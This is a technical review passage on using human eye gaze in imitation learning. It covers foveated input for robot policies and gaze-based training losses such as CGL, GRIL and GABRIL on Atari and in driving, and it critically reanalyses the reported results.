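*Look, Focus, Act* (Chuang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of this approach, which Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi developed for robots from 2020 on. In 2020, Kim and colleagues trained a predictor on human gaze, cropped the image around the predicted point and gave the crop to the policy. The predictor, a mixture density model, could propose several likely points instead of averaging them into one that may lie between two objects. In 2021 they had the robot use the whole image at low resolution for most of a movement and switch to a high-resolution crop for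 the precise part. By 2024 they were also using the direction of gaze to switch between reaching across the workspace and making small local movements.

A crop keeps irrelevant objects out of the policy's input, but it can remove something the robot needs. Giving the policy the whole image during reaching reduces this problem, since that is when the robot has to find things. All these versions need a gaze predictor at deployment.

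### Foveated patches

Chuang and colleagues combined both resolutions in a single input. Their policy uses a vision transformer, a network that turns each image patch into a list of numbers called a token, then compares every token with every other. The computation this takes grows with the square of the number of tokens. A uniform grid of 18 × 18 patches gives 324 tokens and about 105,000 pairs, while 20 tokens give 400 pairs.

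The foveated pattern uses 20 patches, with small ones around the gaze point and larger ones in rings further out. The software shifts the image to put the predicted gaze point at the centre of the pattern, fills the empty edges with zeros, and shrinks the large patches to the size of the small ones. The policy therefore receives fine detail near the gaze point and a rough view of everything else.

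Chuang and colleagues collected training data from operators who wore a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes while they controlled two robot arms and a third arm carrying the camera. They recorded 100 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks. They then tried two ways of predicting gaze at deployment. One runs a separate gaze predictor before the policy. The other treats gaze as part of the robot's movement, so the policy outputs its next gaze points together with its next actions.

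Using 20 tokens instead of 324 cut the transformer's computation by 94%. With the separate predictor, training was about seven times faster, and producing a set of actions was about three times faster on batches of 64 images. A robot handles one image at a time, so the practical speed-up may be smaller. A coarse uniform grid of 20 patches needed about as little computation, so the reduction comes from using fewer tokens rather than from gaze. The benefit of gaze is whatever success it adds for the same amount of computation.

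The table averages Chuang and colleagues' results over the six simulated tasks. "Pretrained" means they first trained the vision transformer to reconstruct images. The distractors are small objects placed near the ones the robot had to handle.

| Patches | Pretrained | Pretrained, distractors | Not pretrained | Not pretrained, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 324 | 69.5% | 45.3% | 45.5% | 30.0% |
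| Uniform, 20 | 66.3% | 36.0% | 52.2% | 37.3% |
| Foveated, 20, separate predictor | 73.8% | 50.5% | 67.7% | 49.0% |
| Foveated, 20, gaze predicted with actions | 62.7% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 48.0% |

Matching or beating 324 patches with 20 is a good result. With pretraining and a separate gaze predictor, the foveated policy beat the coarse grid by 7.5 points in ordinary scenes and 14.5 with distractors. The larger gaps without pretraining are harder to interpret, because the separate predictor contains a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while the uniform policies had no pretrained component. When the policy predicted gaze itself, the advantage in ordinary scenes disappeared.

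Chuang and colleagues describe foveation as more robust to distractors. The version with a separate gaze predictor scored higher than the fine grid in cluttered scenes, but it lost about as much when the distractors appeared (23 points with pretraining, against 24 for the fine grid). The version that predicted gaze along with its actions lost much less, about 13 points with pretraining and 3 without.

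On two real-robot tasks, the foveated policy did about as well as the fine-grid policy with far less computation. The foveated policy picked up a ball and dropped it through a hoop in 62% of trials, compared with 64% for the fine-grid policy, and inserted a toothbrush into a hole in 18%, compared with 24%. With distractors, the foveated policy succeeded in 56% of ball trials and 14% of toothbrush trials, compared with 48% and 18% for the fine-grid policy. With only 50 trials per condition, these differences are too small to show that either policy is better.

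These comparisons also leave out that a foveated policy can't directly use most publicly available vision transformers, which are built for a uniform grid. Chuang and colleagues pretrained all their networks on just 60,000 images to keep the comparison fair. They acknowledge that the uniform policies could do better with standard pretrained weights, which would be available to someone choosing a policy for a real robot.

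### When the predictor looks in the wrong place

Pouring from a test tube shows how much a wrong gaze prediction can hurt performance. With pretraining and a separate gaze predictor, the foveated policy succeeded in 92% of ordinary trials but only 30% of trials with distractors, slightly below the fine grid's 32%. Chuang and colleagues say that distractors can pull the predicted gaze away from the right place, particularly in this task. The policy then sees an irrelevant object in fine detail and the tube only coarsely.

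In another task, the robot had to hang a package on a small hook, which meant shifting its gaze from the package to the hook at the edge of the view. The policy that predicted gaze with its actions succeeded in 30% of trials, compared with 68% for the fine grid. It had to find the hook in the coarse outer patches, where it couldn't see the hook clearly, before it could look at it. With the separate predictor, which works from the whole image, the robot succeeded in 57% of trials. *Imitation Learning for Active Neck Motion Enabling Robot Manipulation* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a robot with a movable neck, whose gaze predictions normally landed on the object but could miss when the object was at the edge of the view.

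The filter can remove useful information even when the gaze prediction is correct. Pani and Yang blurred the input of a vision-language-action model away from the peak of the predicted gaze map and left the rest of the model unchanged. On LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks, the success rate fell from 85.9% to 78.5%. They suggest that the blur removed context such as the shape of the table and alternative places to grasp. This seems plausible for tasks in which the robot has to find an object by its position, such as "between the plate and the ramekin". As with the ladle, the robot needs to know about more than one object, but a gaze point covers only one at a time.

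*Policy-based Foveated Imaging and Perception* (Xiao, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) did not use human gaze, but it measured how much performance drops when the high-resolution part of an image is badly placed. Its system receives the whole scene at low resolution and one window at full resolution, and it learns where to put the window. In a simulated task where two robot arms fit one object into another, the robot brought the objects into stable contact in 61% of trials with full-resolution images, and in 57% with one-sixteenth of the pixels and a well-placed window. Shrinking the whole image to the same number of pixels gave 51%. A window fixed at the centre kept 82% of the full-resolution performance, or about 50% of trials, which was no better than shrinking the whole image. A window that moved through the scene in a fixed order did worse, keeping 72%, or about 44% of trials.

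### Newer systems, with and without human gaze

*Gaze2Act* avoids prediction errors by keeping a person involved, using their gaze in deployment as well as in training. This suits an assistive robot, but it means the agent cannot work alone.

Other recent systems do not use human gaze. *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that learns where to look by reinforcement learning, without recordings of human gaze. One module chooses an object to look at and another keeps the gaze on it, while the policy that moves the grippers learns by behavioural cloning. To put a straw into a cup of bubble tea, the robot looks at the cup, then the straw, then the place where the straw goes in. Such sequences can resemble those of a person.

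*FoveaVLA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language-action model to predict which region it will need to see next. The training target is a box around the gripper, the object and, if the task has one, the place where the object should go. These boxes come from existing annotations of robot recordings. The robot moves for eight steps, then takes a new image and crops it around the predicted box. The policy receives this crop in high resolution, together with the whole view.

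Their experiments separate two possible benefits of such a signal, learning to predict the important region and seeing it more closely. With two fixed cameras and no depth information, the model succeeded in 25.0% of 48 real-robot trials. Training it to predict the boxes without using them for crops raised this to 31.3%, and adding the crops raised it to 66.7%. Most of the improvement came from the extra detail in the crops. This may not carry over to Atari, where the original frames are only 160 × 210 pixels, so a crop can recover much less detail.

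The crops worked even though the predicted boxes were fairly rough. On held-out recordings, only 48% of them matched the annotated boxes by the usual standard, which requires the shared area to be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Chen, Zha and colleagues made the policy tolerate such errors by cropping a wider area than the box and randomly shifting and enlarging the crops during training. They also replaced 10% of the training crops with the whole view. These measures should help gaze-based crops too.

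Their box has an advantage over a gaze point because it can include both the object and its destination. It also works with existing datasets that have no eye-tracking data. But they did not compare it with human gaze, so it is unclear whether tracking the operators' gaze would have produced better crops than labelling the objects.

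## Using gaze to train the agent's internal attention

Gaze can also go into the training loss instead of the policy's input. The policy receives the ordinary image, and training penalises it when its internal features do not match where the demonstrator looked. The finished agent needs no eye tracker or gaze predictor, so it avoids failures like the one with the test tube, where distractors drew the predicted gaze to the wrong place.

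The drawback is that gaze has less influence on what the agent does. The policy can still use an object that the loss discouraged it from attending to, whereas a mask would have removed that object from its input.

### The coverage-based gaze loss

One such loss is the coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) of Saran, Short and colleagues. It grew out of their comparison of human gaze with agents that had learned six Atari games by reinforcement learning, without any gaze data. For each game, they took 100 frames, estimated which parts of the image affected the agent's output, and measured the KL divergence from the human gaze map to the agent's map. The divergence ranged from 1.72 to 3.55 when the gaze and the agent came from the same game, and from 3.13 to 14.61 when they came from different games.

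This is fairly weak evidence that good agents attend to what people look at, because different games put the action in different parts of the screen. For Phoenix, the Phoenix agent's maps matched human gaze only slightly better than the Ms. Pac-Man agent's did (3.55 against 3.59). But the comparison also showed that the Breakout agent attended to more of the screen than people looked at, so Saran, Short and colleagues wanted a loss that would penalise a network for missing what the player looked at but not for attending elsewhere.

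CGL works on the network's last convolutional layer. At each position in the image, this layer outputs several numbers, one per channel, and each channel responds to a different visual pattern. A 1 × 1 convolution, which is a weighted sum of the channels, collapses them into a single number $f_{ij}$ per position. A softmax then turns the grid into positive values that add up to 1:

$$f'_{ij} = \frac{e^{f_{ij}}}{\sum_{k,l} e^{f_{kl}}}$$

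The gaze map $g$ also adds up to 1, so the two can be compared as probability distributions. CGL is the KL divergence from the gaze map to this activation map:

$$\mathrm{CGL}(g, f') = \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,\ln\frac{g_{ij}+\epsilon}{f'_{ij}+\epsilon}$$

As in the gaze predictor's loss, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. For behavioural cloning, the full loss on one example is

$$-(1-\alpha)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \alpha\,\mathrm{CGL}(g, f')$$

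where $\alpha$ sets the balance between copying the action and matching the gaze. At $\alpha = 0.1$, an error in the action counts nine times as much as an equal error in the activation map, and at $\alpha = 0.9$ it is the other way round.

In principle, the gaze map can come straight from the eye tracker, but Saran, Short and colleagues used predicted maps so that CGL would have the same gaze data as AGIL and the other methods they compared it with. They trained the predictor on the same demonstrations as the agent.

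### The cost of attending elsewhere

Suppose the image has four cells, and the player's gaze map is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). The table gives the loss for five activation maps.

| Activation map | CGL |
|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.69 |
| (0.35, 0.15, 0.5, 0) | 0.69 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.78 |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.79 |

A map that matches the gaze has zero loss, and a uniform map has a loss of $0.7 \ln 2.8 + 0.3 \ln 1.2 = 0.78$. The last row shows how the loss penalizes poor coverage. That map puts nearly all its attention on the cell where the player looked most and almost none on the second cell, so its loss is slightly higher than the uniform map's.

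The loss indirectly penalizes activations in places where the demonstrator did not look, although Saran, Short and colleagues say it does not. Every term is multiplied by $g_{ij}$, which is zero in those places, but the softmax forces the activation map to add up to 1, so whatever goes to the third and fourth cells has to come from the first two. The map (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25) has the right proportions where the player looked but puts half its total elsewhere. Its loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which is most of the penalty for ignoring gaze altogether. In general, if a share $m$ of the map follows the gaze exactly and the rest falls outside it, the loss is $-\ln m$, which is 0.11 when $m$ is 90% and 0.69 when it is 50%.

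The gradient leads to the same conclusion. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the activation at one position is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CGL}}{\partial f_{ij}} = f'_{ij} - g_{ij}$$

Where the player did not look, $g_{ij}$ is zero and the derivative is positive, so gradient descent lowers the activation there. In the second row of the table, the derivative is 0.25 for each of the last two cells. The loss does not depend on how the outside share is divided, so the second and third rows have the same loss.

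The claim is closer to the truth for the network as a whole, because only the collapsed map has to add up to 1, not the channels behind it. If training can set the weights in the 1 × 1 convolution, the collapsed map can draw on a channel that responds to the ball while another channel, with a weight near zero, represents the bricks, and the policy can use both. If the weights were fixed and equal, it would be much harder to represent the bricks without incurring a penalty.

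### Results for behavioural cloning

Saran, Short and colleagues tested CGL on the 20 games of Atari-HEAD. With 15 minutes of demonstrations per game, adding CGL to behavioural cloning raised scores by an average of 95.1%, compared with 10.1% for AGIL. Cloning with CGL beat plain cloning on 19 games and AGIL on 15. With 300 minutes, it beat plain cloning on all 20 games, by an average of 86.2%.

This comparison is cleaner than the ones for AGIL. The policies with and without CGL receive the same single frame and have essentially the same network, so the gain can't come from a larger policy. The agent also receives no gaze map during play, so it can't get information about movement from one.

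As with AGIL, a single game with a very low baseline score can dominate the average, because a gain has no upper limit while a loss rarely exceeds 100%. With 15 minutes of data, CGL raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge from 100 to 1,200, a gain of 1,100%. Without that game, CGL's average gain falls from 95.1% to 42%, while AGIL's rises from 10.1% to 16% because AGIL scored zero on it. CGL's median gain over all 20 games, 47%, is a better summary and still a large effect.

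Some of the baselines are also odd. On Alien, plain cloning scored 1,575 with 15 minutes of data but only 694 with 300 minutes. CGL scored about 2,040 and 2,030 with the same amounts, so its gain over cloning rose from 30% to 192% because cloning's score fell.

The choice of $\alpha$ is a bigger worry. Saran, Short and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 0.9, but they do not explain, in the paper or its appendix, how they chose among them or on what data. They ran AGIL with the settings from its original paper, and plain cloning has no $\alpha$ to tune. If they kept whichever value gave the highest game score, CGL's result for each game is the best of seven attempts, compared with a single attempt for plain cloning.

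Suppose gaze made no difference and scores varied only by chance between training runs. The best of seven runs would beat a single run seven times out of eight. If $\alpha$ was chosen separately for each game, the best runs would have about a one in four chance of winning at least 19 of 20 games. The number of games won would then be poor evidence that gaze helps.

The size of the gains is better evidence. The best of seven runs lies on average about 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, so luck would produce a gain of around 47% only if the standard deviation between runs were about a third of the mean score. That is a lot of variation, but it is possible. When the researchers gave AGIL's network the plain image twice, with no gaze, the 300-minute score nearly doubled on Alien and fell by 61% on Demon Attack. They averaged each score over 30 episodes of a trained policy, which shows how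 much that policy's play varies but not how much the score would change if the network were trained again.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues later trained eight networks per game on their own recordings of 15 games and found that CGL improved on cloning by only 1.4% on average. Saran, Short and colleagues themselves list the need for extensive tuning as a limitation of the method.

### Cloning from observation

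Behavioural cloning from observation is used when a recording shows what happened but not which buttons the demonstrator pressed. In the first stage, the agent tries out actions on its own and learns an inverse dynamics model, which estimates what action led from one frame to the next. In the second stage, it uses the model to label the demonstrator's frames with actions and learns to imitate those actions. Saran, Short and colleagues added CGL to the second stage and reported average gains of 160.9% with 15 minutes of demonstrations and 343.6% with 300 minutes.

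The second figure depends almost entirely on Centipede, where the baseline scored 184 points and the agent with CGL scored 8,391, a gain of 4,460%. Without Centipede, the average gain is 101%. The median gain is 11%, since the score did not change on six of the 18 games in the average.

The average also leaves out games where the baseline scored zero and the new agent did not, because the percentage gain would be infinite. With 15 minutes of data, this excludes six games. Saran, Short and colleagues point out that the exclusion understates the improvement, but the new agent's scores in some of those games were still extremely low, such as 0.6 points on Breakout.

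### Replacing gaze with motion

Saran, Short and colleagues tested whether CGL helps only by highlighting movement. They kept the loss but replaced the gaze map with the difference between the first and last of the four frames the policy receives. They tried the same nine values of $\alpha$ for both versions, so this comparison is fairer than the one with AGIL.

With 300 minutes of data, the reported averages are much better with gaze. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the game-by-game results, using only the games for which both versions have a percentage gain.

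| Data and map | Mean gain as reported | Mean without Centipede | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, gaze | 160.9% | 131% | 38% |
| 15 minutes, motion | 134.3% | 112% | 44% |
| 300 minutes, gaze | 343.6% | 108% | 21% |
| 300 minutes, motion | 212.9% | 108% | 56% |

With 300 minutes of data, gaze's entire advantage over motion in mean score comes from Centipede. Gaze scored higher on four games and motion on six, with ten ties. With 15 minutes, each scored higher on six games, with eight ties. Saran, Short and colleagues conclude that gaze provides stronger guidance than motion, but these results support that only for particular games.

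Gaze beat motion with both amounts of data in Berzerk, Centipede and River Raid. The River Raid result makes sense because the whole landscape scrolls, so a map of movement highlights the riverbanks along with the enemies. With 15 minutes of data, agents trained with gaze scored about 1,250 points in that game, and agents trained with motion scored 236.

On Ms. Pac-Man, the agents trained with gaze and those trained with motion all scored exactly 210 points in every one of their 30 episodes, with either amount of data. On Freeway, both averaged 21.30 points every time, and so did gaze-modulated dropout. These agents had probably learned to repeat one action or a short fixed routine. The baseline scored 60 on Ms. Pac-Man, so 210 points count as a gain of 250%, but ordinary cloning with CGL reached 1,348 on that game with 15 minutes of data. Saran, Short and colleagues acknowledge that the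 inverse dynamics model failed on up to seven of the 20 games. An agent trained on wrong action labels won't play well no matter where it attends, so these experiments are a poor test of what gaze can add.

### Predicting gaze and action together

Bera and colleagues (2021) put gaze into the loss in another way. Their method, Gaze Regularized Imitation Learning (GRIL), trains one network to predict both what the demonstrator did and where the demonstrator looked. The demonstrators used a simulated quadrotor drone to search for a truck and fly to it. *Leveraging Eye Gaze to Enhance Imitation Learning*, Bera's account of the project, describes how the network processes camera frames and readings from the drone's other sensors, then combines them into a shared set of features that it uses for both predictions.

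With squared errors, the usual choice for continuous values, a loss of this kind has the form

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert p - \hat p \rVert^2$$

where $a$ is the pilot's action, $p$ is the pilot's gaze point, the hats mark the network's predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the gaze term. Errors in the gaze prediction change the shared features, and through them the actions. The drone can ignore the gaze output once it is flying, so a wrong prediction has no direct effect on its movements.

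Bera and colleagues reported that the policy trained with gaze completed the task more often than one trained on actions alone, and took more efficient paths. In one of the project's videos, the policy trained without gaze loses track of a truck that was already in view, while the policy trained with gaze reaches it. Although this is only one flight, it suggests how the gaze term could help. Pilots presumably keep their eyes on the truck once they have found it, so a network trained to predict their gaze has to keep track of where the truck is.

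*Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction*, a later account of GRIL, reports that GRIL outperformed several other gaze-based methods on this task and generalised to situations missing from the training data. In one of these situations, the truck was moving, whereas it had been stationary in training. GRIL often found and followed the moving truck, but so did behavioural cloning with CGL and behavioural cloning without gaze. Gaze was therefore not necessary for this kind of generalisation.

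The drone task suits gaze well because the pilot looks at the place the drone has to reach. The simulator tracks the truck's location, so it could supply the truck's position in the image as a training target without an eye tracker. Training the same network on that target would show whether gaze adds anything beyond the location of one object.

Atari games have more going on at once, and GRIL's benefit there was small. In tests by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, it scored higher than cloning on 11 of 15 games, with an average gain of 5.2% and a median of 1.8%. Much of the average came from Breakout, where the score rose from 6.8 to 9.8. Without Breakout, the average gain was 2.4%.

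### What each loss requires the network to represent

CGL constrains where the network's features are active. The collapsed map has to be high where the player looked, and it can't be high there without being lower elsewhere. GRIL requires only that the gaze point can be computed from the features. They can hold that information in any form, and the loss does not require any part of the image to have weaker features. GRIL therefore comes closer to what Saran, Short and colleagues wanted from CGL, which was to penalize the network for missing what the demonstrator looked at but not for using the rest of the image. However, this also means that GRIL's gaze term does not discourage the network from relying on an irrelevant part of the image.

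The losses also differ when people divide their gaze between two places. Suppose that in similar scenes, half of the recorded looks land 20% of the way across the image and half land at 80%. A network that minimises squared error will predict the midpoint, where nobody looked, because its average squared error there is 0.09, compared with 0.18 at either real place. With CGL, the activation map can have two peaks, and the best map for these scenes puts half its total on each. A single point is probably enough for a pilot following one truck, but it is a worse fit while the pilot is still searching, or in Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has to watch several ghosts.

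A policy can do well on either loss and still base its actions on other parts of the image. With CGL, the channels that follow the player's gaze may have little influence on the action. With GRIL, some of the shared features may serve only to predict gaze while the action depends on others. This is less likely when the network is small and has little room for features that serve only one purpose, or when the gaze-related features also help to predict the action.

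## Whether gaze stops agents from relying on the wrong cue

Higher scores alone don't show that gaze prevents causal confusion, because a gaze loss could also raise scores by helping an agent find useful objects faster. A more direct test is to plant a misleading cue in the training data and check whether the agent comes to rely on it.

### The printed-action test

De Haan and colleagues printed the demonstrator's previous action as a small number in the lower left corner of each Atari frame. A player holding a key down is usually still holding it in the next frame, so the number predicts the next action well. When the agent plays, however, the number shows the agent's own last action, so an agent that has learned to copy it tends to keep doing whatever it did first.

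Networks trained on frames with the number either needed many more demonstrations to play as well as identical networks trained on clean frames, or never played as well. In Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations better than the networks trained on clean frames but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues address this problem by training one network to act on many different combinations of possible causes. They then find the right combination by trying them in the game or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the combinations lead to different actions. Trying a bad combination is dangerous in a real car, and the expert may no longer be available. Gaze is attractive because it can be recorded during the demonstrations and requires no further trials or questions.

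### CGL's results

Saran and Short ran this test on 20 games, with 15 minutes of Atari-HEAD data for each. Printing the action lowered scores by an average of 47.8% for plain cloning and 34.0% for cloning with CGL. The difference was clearest in Hero, where plain cloning fell from 13,255 points to 110, while cloning with CGL fell from 19,023 to 10,038.

Results on the other games are more mixed. CGL lost a smaller share of its score than cloning on 11 games and a larger share on eight. In Enduro, its score rose from 4.2 to 8.3 when the number appeared, which counts as a 98% gain even though both scores are tiny. Without Enduro, the average losses are 46.6% for cloning and 40.9% for CGL. The median losses differ more, at 57.4% for cloning and 22.9% for CGL.

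Saran and Short also report that CGL outperformed cloning by an average of 571% when both had the number on screen, but the average falls to about 100% without Hero. The median gain was 49%, close to the 47% on frames without the number. If gaze mainly protected the agent from the number, CGL's advantage should have grown when the number appeared. It did in Hero and Alien, but not in the typical game.

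The test is also easier for gaze methods than real driving would be, because a dashboard light can attract a driver's gaze. Saran and Short added the numbers to the Atari-HEAD recordings after the games were played, so the numbers could not have attracted the players' gaze.

### GABRIL's argument

Banayeeanzade and colleagues support GABRIL with a proof that gaze can prevent causal confusion under certain conditions. They write $s$ for the causes of the right action and $t$ for the nuisance variables, which they call confounding factors. A policy $\pi$ is robust if changing the confounding factors does not change how it acts on the observation $o$:

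$$P(\pi(o) \mid \mathrm{do}(s,t)) = P(\pi(o) \mid \mathrm{do}(s,t'))$$

The "do" means that someone sets the factors to these values, for example by switching the dashboard light on by hand instead of waiting for it to come on when the driver brakes.

The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the demonstrator's gaze $g$ also stays the same when only the confounding factors change:

$$P(g \mid \mathrm{do}(s,t)) = P(g \mid \mathrm{do}(s,t'))$$

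The second concerns the network. An encoder $\psi$ turns the image into features, and a second part $f$ turns the features into an action, so $\pi(o) = f(\psi(o))$. A function $\phi$ computes the gaze map from the same features, so $g = \phi(\psi(o))$. The assumption is that $\phi$ is invertible, which means that the features can be recovered exactly from the gaze map. Then

$$\pi(o) = f(\phi^{-1}(g))$$

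and the action depends on the image only through gaze. Since gaze does not change with the confounding factors, neither does the action.

Neither assumption holds in practice, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge. Confounding factors can distract experts, so gaze may change with those factors. An invertible $\phi$ would make the policy nearly useless. A driver may look at a traffic light in the same way whether it is red or green, so a network whose features held only what gaze reveals could not distinguish the two. The features need to contain more than gaze, and the extra information can include the misleading cue. The proof is therefore a reason to try a gaze loss, but it does not guarantee anything about a network trained with one.

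### The loss GABRIL uses

GABRIL takes the output of the last convolutional layer, replaces each value with its absolute value, and averages over the channels to get one number per position. After a softmax, it enlarges the result to the size of the image. This is $\phi$ in practice. The gaze loss is the squared difference between this map and the time-smoothed gaze mask, averaged over the $M$ pixels of each mask and the $N$ training examples:

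$$\mathcal L_{GP} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal L = \mathcal L_{BC} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{GP}$$

Here $\mathcal L_{BC}$ is the ordinary cloning loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the gaze term.

GABRIL differs from CGL in two ways that should make it harder for a network to rely on a small, isolated cue. First, it gives all channels equal weight. With CGL, the network may be able to represent the printed number in a channel that contributes little to the activation map.

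GABRIL also differs from CGL in using squared error. In the earlier example of four cells with a gaze map of (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), CGL gives the same loss to the activation maps (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.35, 0.15, 0.5, 0), but their total squared errors are 0.27 and 0.40. GABRIL's mask has a different scale, but the second map still has the larger error. GABRIL therefore penalizes a bright spot on one irrelevant object more than the same amount of activation spread thinly.

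The loss makes the number less prominent in the features but doesn't remove it. Later layers can amplify a weak activation, so the number can still affect the action.

### Ten methods on the same games

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared GABRIL with earlier methods on their own recordings of 15 Atari games, with and without the printed action. They trained eight networks for each method and game, evaluated each network 100 times, and tuned every method's settings. This protocol is much better than those used in most earlier comparisons.

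OREO, one of the rival methods, uses no gaze. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) train a network on the demonstration frames, with 512 codes available. Such a network can learn to give similar objects the same code. While the policy trains, they switch off each code at random half the time, which hides every part of the image that has that code. A policy can't rely heavily on the printed number if the number keeps disappearing. But the method uses no information about which objects matter, so it hides the ball as often as the number.

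In the OREO paper's own tests on 27 games with the printed action, OREO raised the average score from 73.2% to 105.6%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. The median rose less, from 44.1% to 51.2%.

The table shows each method's average gain over plain cloning in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparison. The last column shows the share of its score that each method lost, on average, when the action was printed, calculated from their game-by-game scores. ViSaRL here means adding the gaze map as an extra input channel.

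| Method | Gain, clean frames | Gain, action printed | Score lost to the printed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | – | – | 30% |
| ViSaRL | −11.8% | −1.4% | 22% |
| CGL | 1.4% | 0.8% | 30% |
| AGIL | 3.5% | 8.0% | 26% |
| GRIL | 5.2% | 12.8% | 25% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% | 25% |
| OREO (no gaze) | 13.0% | 11.3% | 31% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 22% |
| OREO with GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% | 24% |
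| Gaze-modulated dropout with GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% | 23% |

On clean frames, GABRIL did no better on average than OREO, so gaze was not necessary for a gain of that size. When the action was printed on the frames as a number, GABRIL's advantage over cloning doubled, while OREO's shrank slightly. This pattern would be expected if gaze gives some specific protection against the number, and it is clearer than anything in CGL's own results. With the number present, GABRIL beat cloning on 14 of the 15 games, by a median of 21.5%, and it lost a smaller share of its score than cloning did on 13.

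Gaze protects the agent only partly. Adding the number to the frames lowered cloning's score by 30% and GABRIL's by 22%, so the gaze loss prevented about a quarter of the drop. Plain cloning on clean frames also outscored GABRIL on frames with the number in 11 of the 15 games. Gaze is therefore more useful when the misleading cue is unknown, since someone who knows what it is would usually do better to cover it up.

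The last column can mislead on its own because it shows only the share of its score that each method lost. ViSaRL lost as small a share as GABRIL, but it started from a lower score and remained slightly worse than cloning on average.

The combinations have the best results in the table. OREO and GABRIL seem to help in different ways, since together they gained 21.9% on clean frames, compared with 13.0% for each alone. The combination with gaze-modulated dropout scored slightly higher but, unlike OREO with GABRIL, it needs a gaze map during play.

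### The 179% figure

According to the abstract, GABRIL's improvement over cloning is around 179% larger than that of other baselines. This figure compares improvements, so it does not mean that the agent's score nearly tripled. If one method improves on cloning by 5% and another by 14%, the second improvement is 180% larger, but the second agent's score is only about 9% higher.

The averages in the table do not give 179% for any obvious comparison. GABRIL's improvement is 150% larger than that of GRIL, the best of the other methods that add a gaze loss, on clean frames and 112% larger with the action printed. It is 51% larger than that of gaze-modulated dropout with the action printed, and no larger than OREO's on clean frames. The gains of 13.0% and 27.1% are much more informative.

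### Why CGL did so much worse

CGL's average gain of 1.4% is far below the 95.1% and 86.2% in Saran and Short's own tests. Both groups calculate gains in the same way. A few extreme games do not explain the gap either, because the median gains also differ widely (47% in Saran and Short's tests with 15 minutes of data, against 0.1% in the other group's).

The difference remains on the eleven games that appear in both papers, so the choice of games doesn't explain it either. On those games, CGL's average gain is 45% with 15 minutes of data and 70% with 300 minutes in Saran and Short's figures, but 1.8% in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' figures.

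The demonstrations may partly explain the smaller gain from gaze. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded episodes in which the player was distracted or did not beat the best reinforcement learning agents. Plain cloning on the remaining episodes scored 506 points in Seaquest, for example, compared with 194 and 176 on the two amounts of Atari-HEAD data. Gaze may help less when the actions alone are good training material. The same number of extra points is also a smaller percentage gain over a higher baseline.

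Tuning may matter more. It may have inflated Saran and Short's gains, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues may also have set CGL's weight too low. On four of the 15 games, CGL scored within 0.2% of plain cloning on clean frames, as would be expected if the gaze term had almost no effect on training. In DemonAttack, the two scored 733.3 and 733.9, while the other methods ranged from 491 to 1,563.

Each group tested its own method against someone else's and found its own better. People usually know best how to tune the method they invented. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues report strong results for OREO and gaze-modulated dropout, which suggests that they tested those methods reasonably fairly, and their eight training runs per game make their figures less vulnerable to chance. CGL's true benefit on good demonstrations is probably much closer to their estimate than to 95%, but a group with no method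 of its own in the comparison could better settle the question.

### Training with less gaze data

Most existing demonstrations have no gaze data, so it would be useful if recording gaze for a small part of a dataset were enough. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether it is on Seaquest and DemonAttack. They trained the networks on the actions in every demonstration but applied the gaze loss to only a fraction of the demonstrations. The networks still performed reasonably well with 20% of the gaze data.

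This is encouraging, but these are the two games on which GABRIL gained most over cloning on clean frames (33% and 53%). In a game where all the gaze data gives a gain of 8%, any gain from a fifth of it may be hard to detect.

### Gaze in driving

Unlike the printed number, which is an artificial cue in a fixed place, misleading cues in driving occur naturally and move around. In *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024) studied an existing driving network, Learning by Cheating, in the CARLA simulator. It sometimes stopped at a red light and stayed there after the light turned green. At other times it set off when the opposing traffic moved, although its own light was still red.

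Their method changes the image instead of comparing activation maps with gaze. For each training image $x$, they make one copy $x_{+}$ with the places the driver did not look at blurred, and another copy $x_{-}$ with the places the driver did look at blurred. With $\varphi$ for the network's internal features, the loss is

$$\max\big(\lVert \varphi(x)-\varphi(x_{+})\rVert^2 - \lVert \varphi(x)-\varphi(x_{-})\rVert^2 + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

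The loss is zero when blurring the driver's gaze area changes the features by at least the margin $\alpha$ more than blurring the rest of the image does. This loss is closer to the definition of a robust policy than an activation loss is, because it penalises the network for responding too strongly to changes in places that the driver ignored. However, it still constrains the features rather than the final action, and it takes three passes through the encoder for each image.

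Biswas and colleagues recorded seven licensed drivers wearing a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker. Motion sickness and recording faults left them with 17 drives, about 70 minutes in total. They fine-tuned the network on these drives and tested it on 36 simulated routes. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for infractions, so the maximum is 100.

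| Training | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Original network | 7.01 |
| Human drives, gaze loss only | 0.42 |
| Human drives, driving and gaze losses | 4.82 |
| Human and automated drives, driving loss only | 7.81 |
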